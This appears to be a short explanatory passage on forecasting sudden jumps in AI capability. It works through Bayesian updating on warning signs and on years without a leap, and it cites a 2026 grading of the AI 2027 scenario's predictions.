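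By Bayes' rule, a sign that is five times as likely before a leap as otherwise should raise a forecaster's probability of a leap from 2% to about 9%. A second sign of the same strength would raise it to about 34%, but only if it were independent of the first. A new design's surprising test results and a company's decision to invest in it, for example, might not be independent, because they could have the same cause.

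Fast progress alone is weak evidence that a sudden jump is coming. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. By November, however, the estimated speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These comparisons help predict when powerful AI will arrive, but they don't show whether capabilities are rising faster than the inputs can explain.

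A few years without a leap would not be very informative either. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a leap over the next three years is equally likely to be 1% or 8%. If no leap occurs in that time, her confidence in the 8% figure should fall only from 50% to about 48%.
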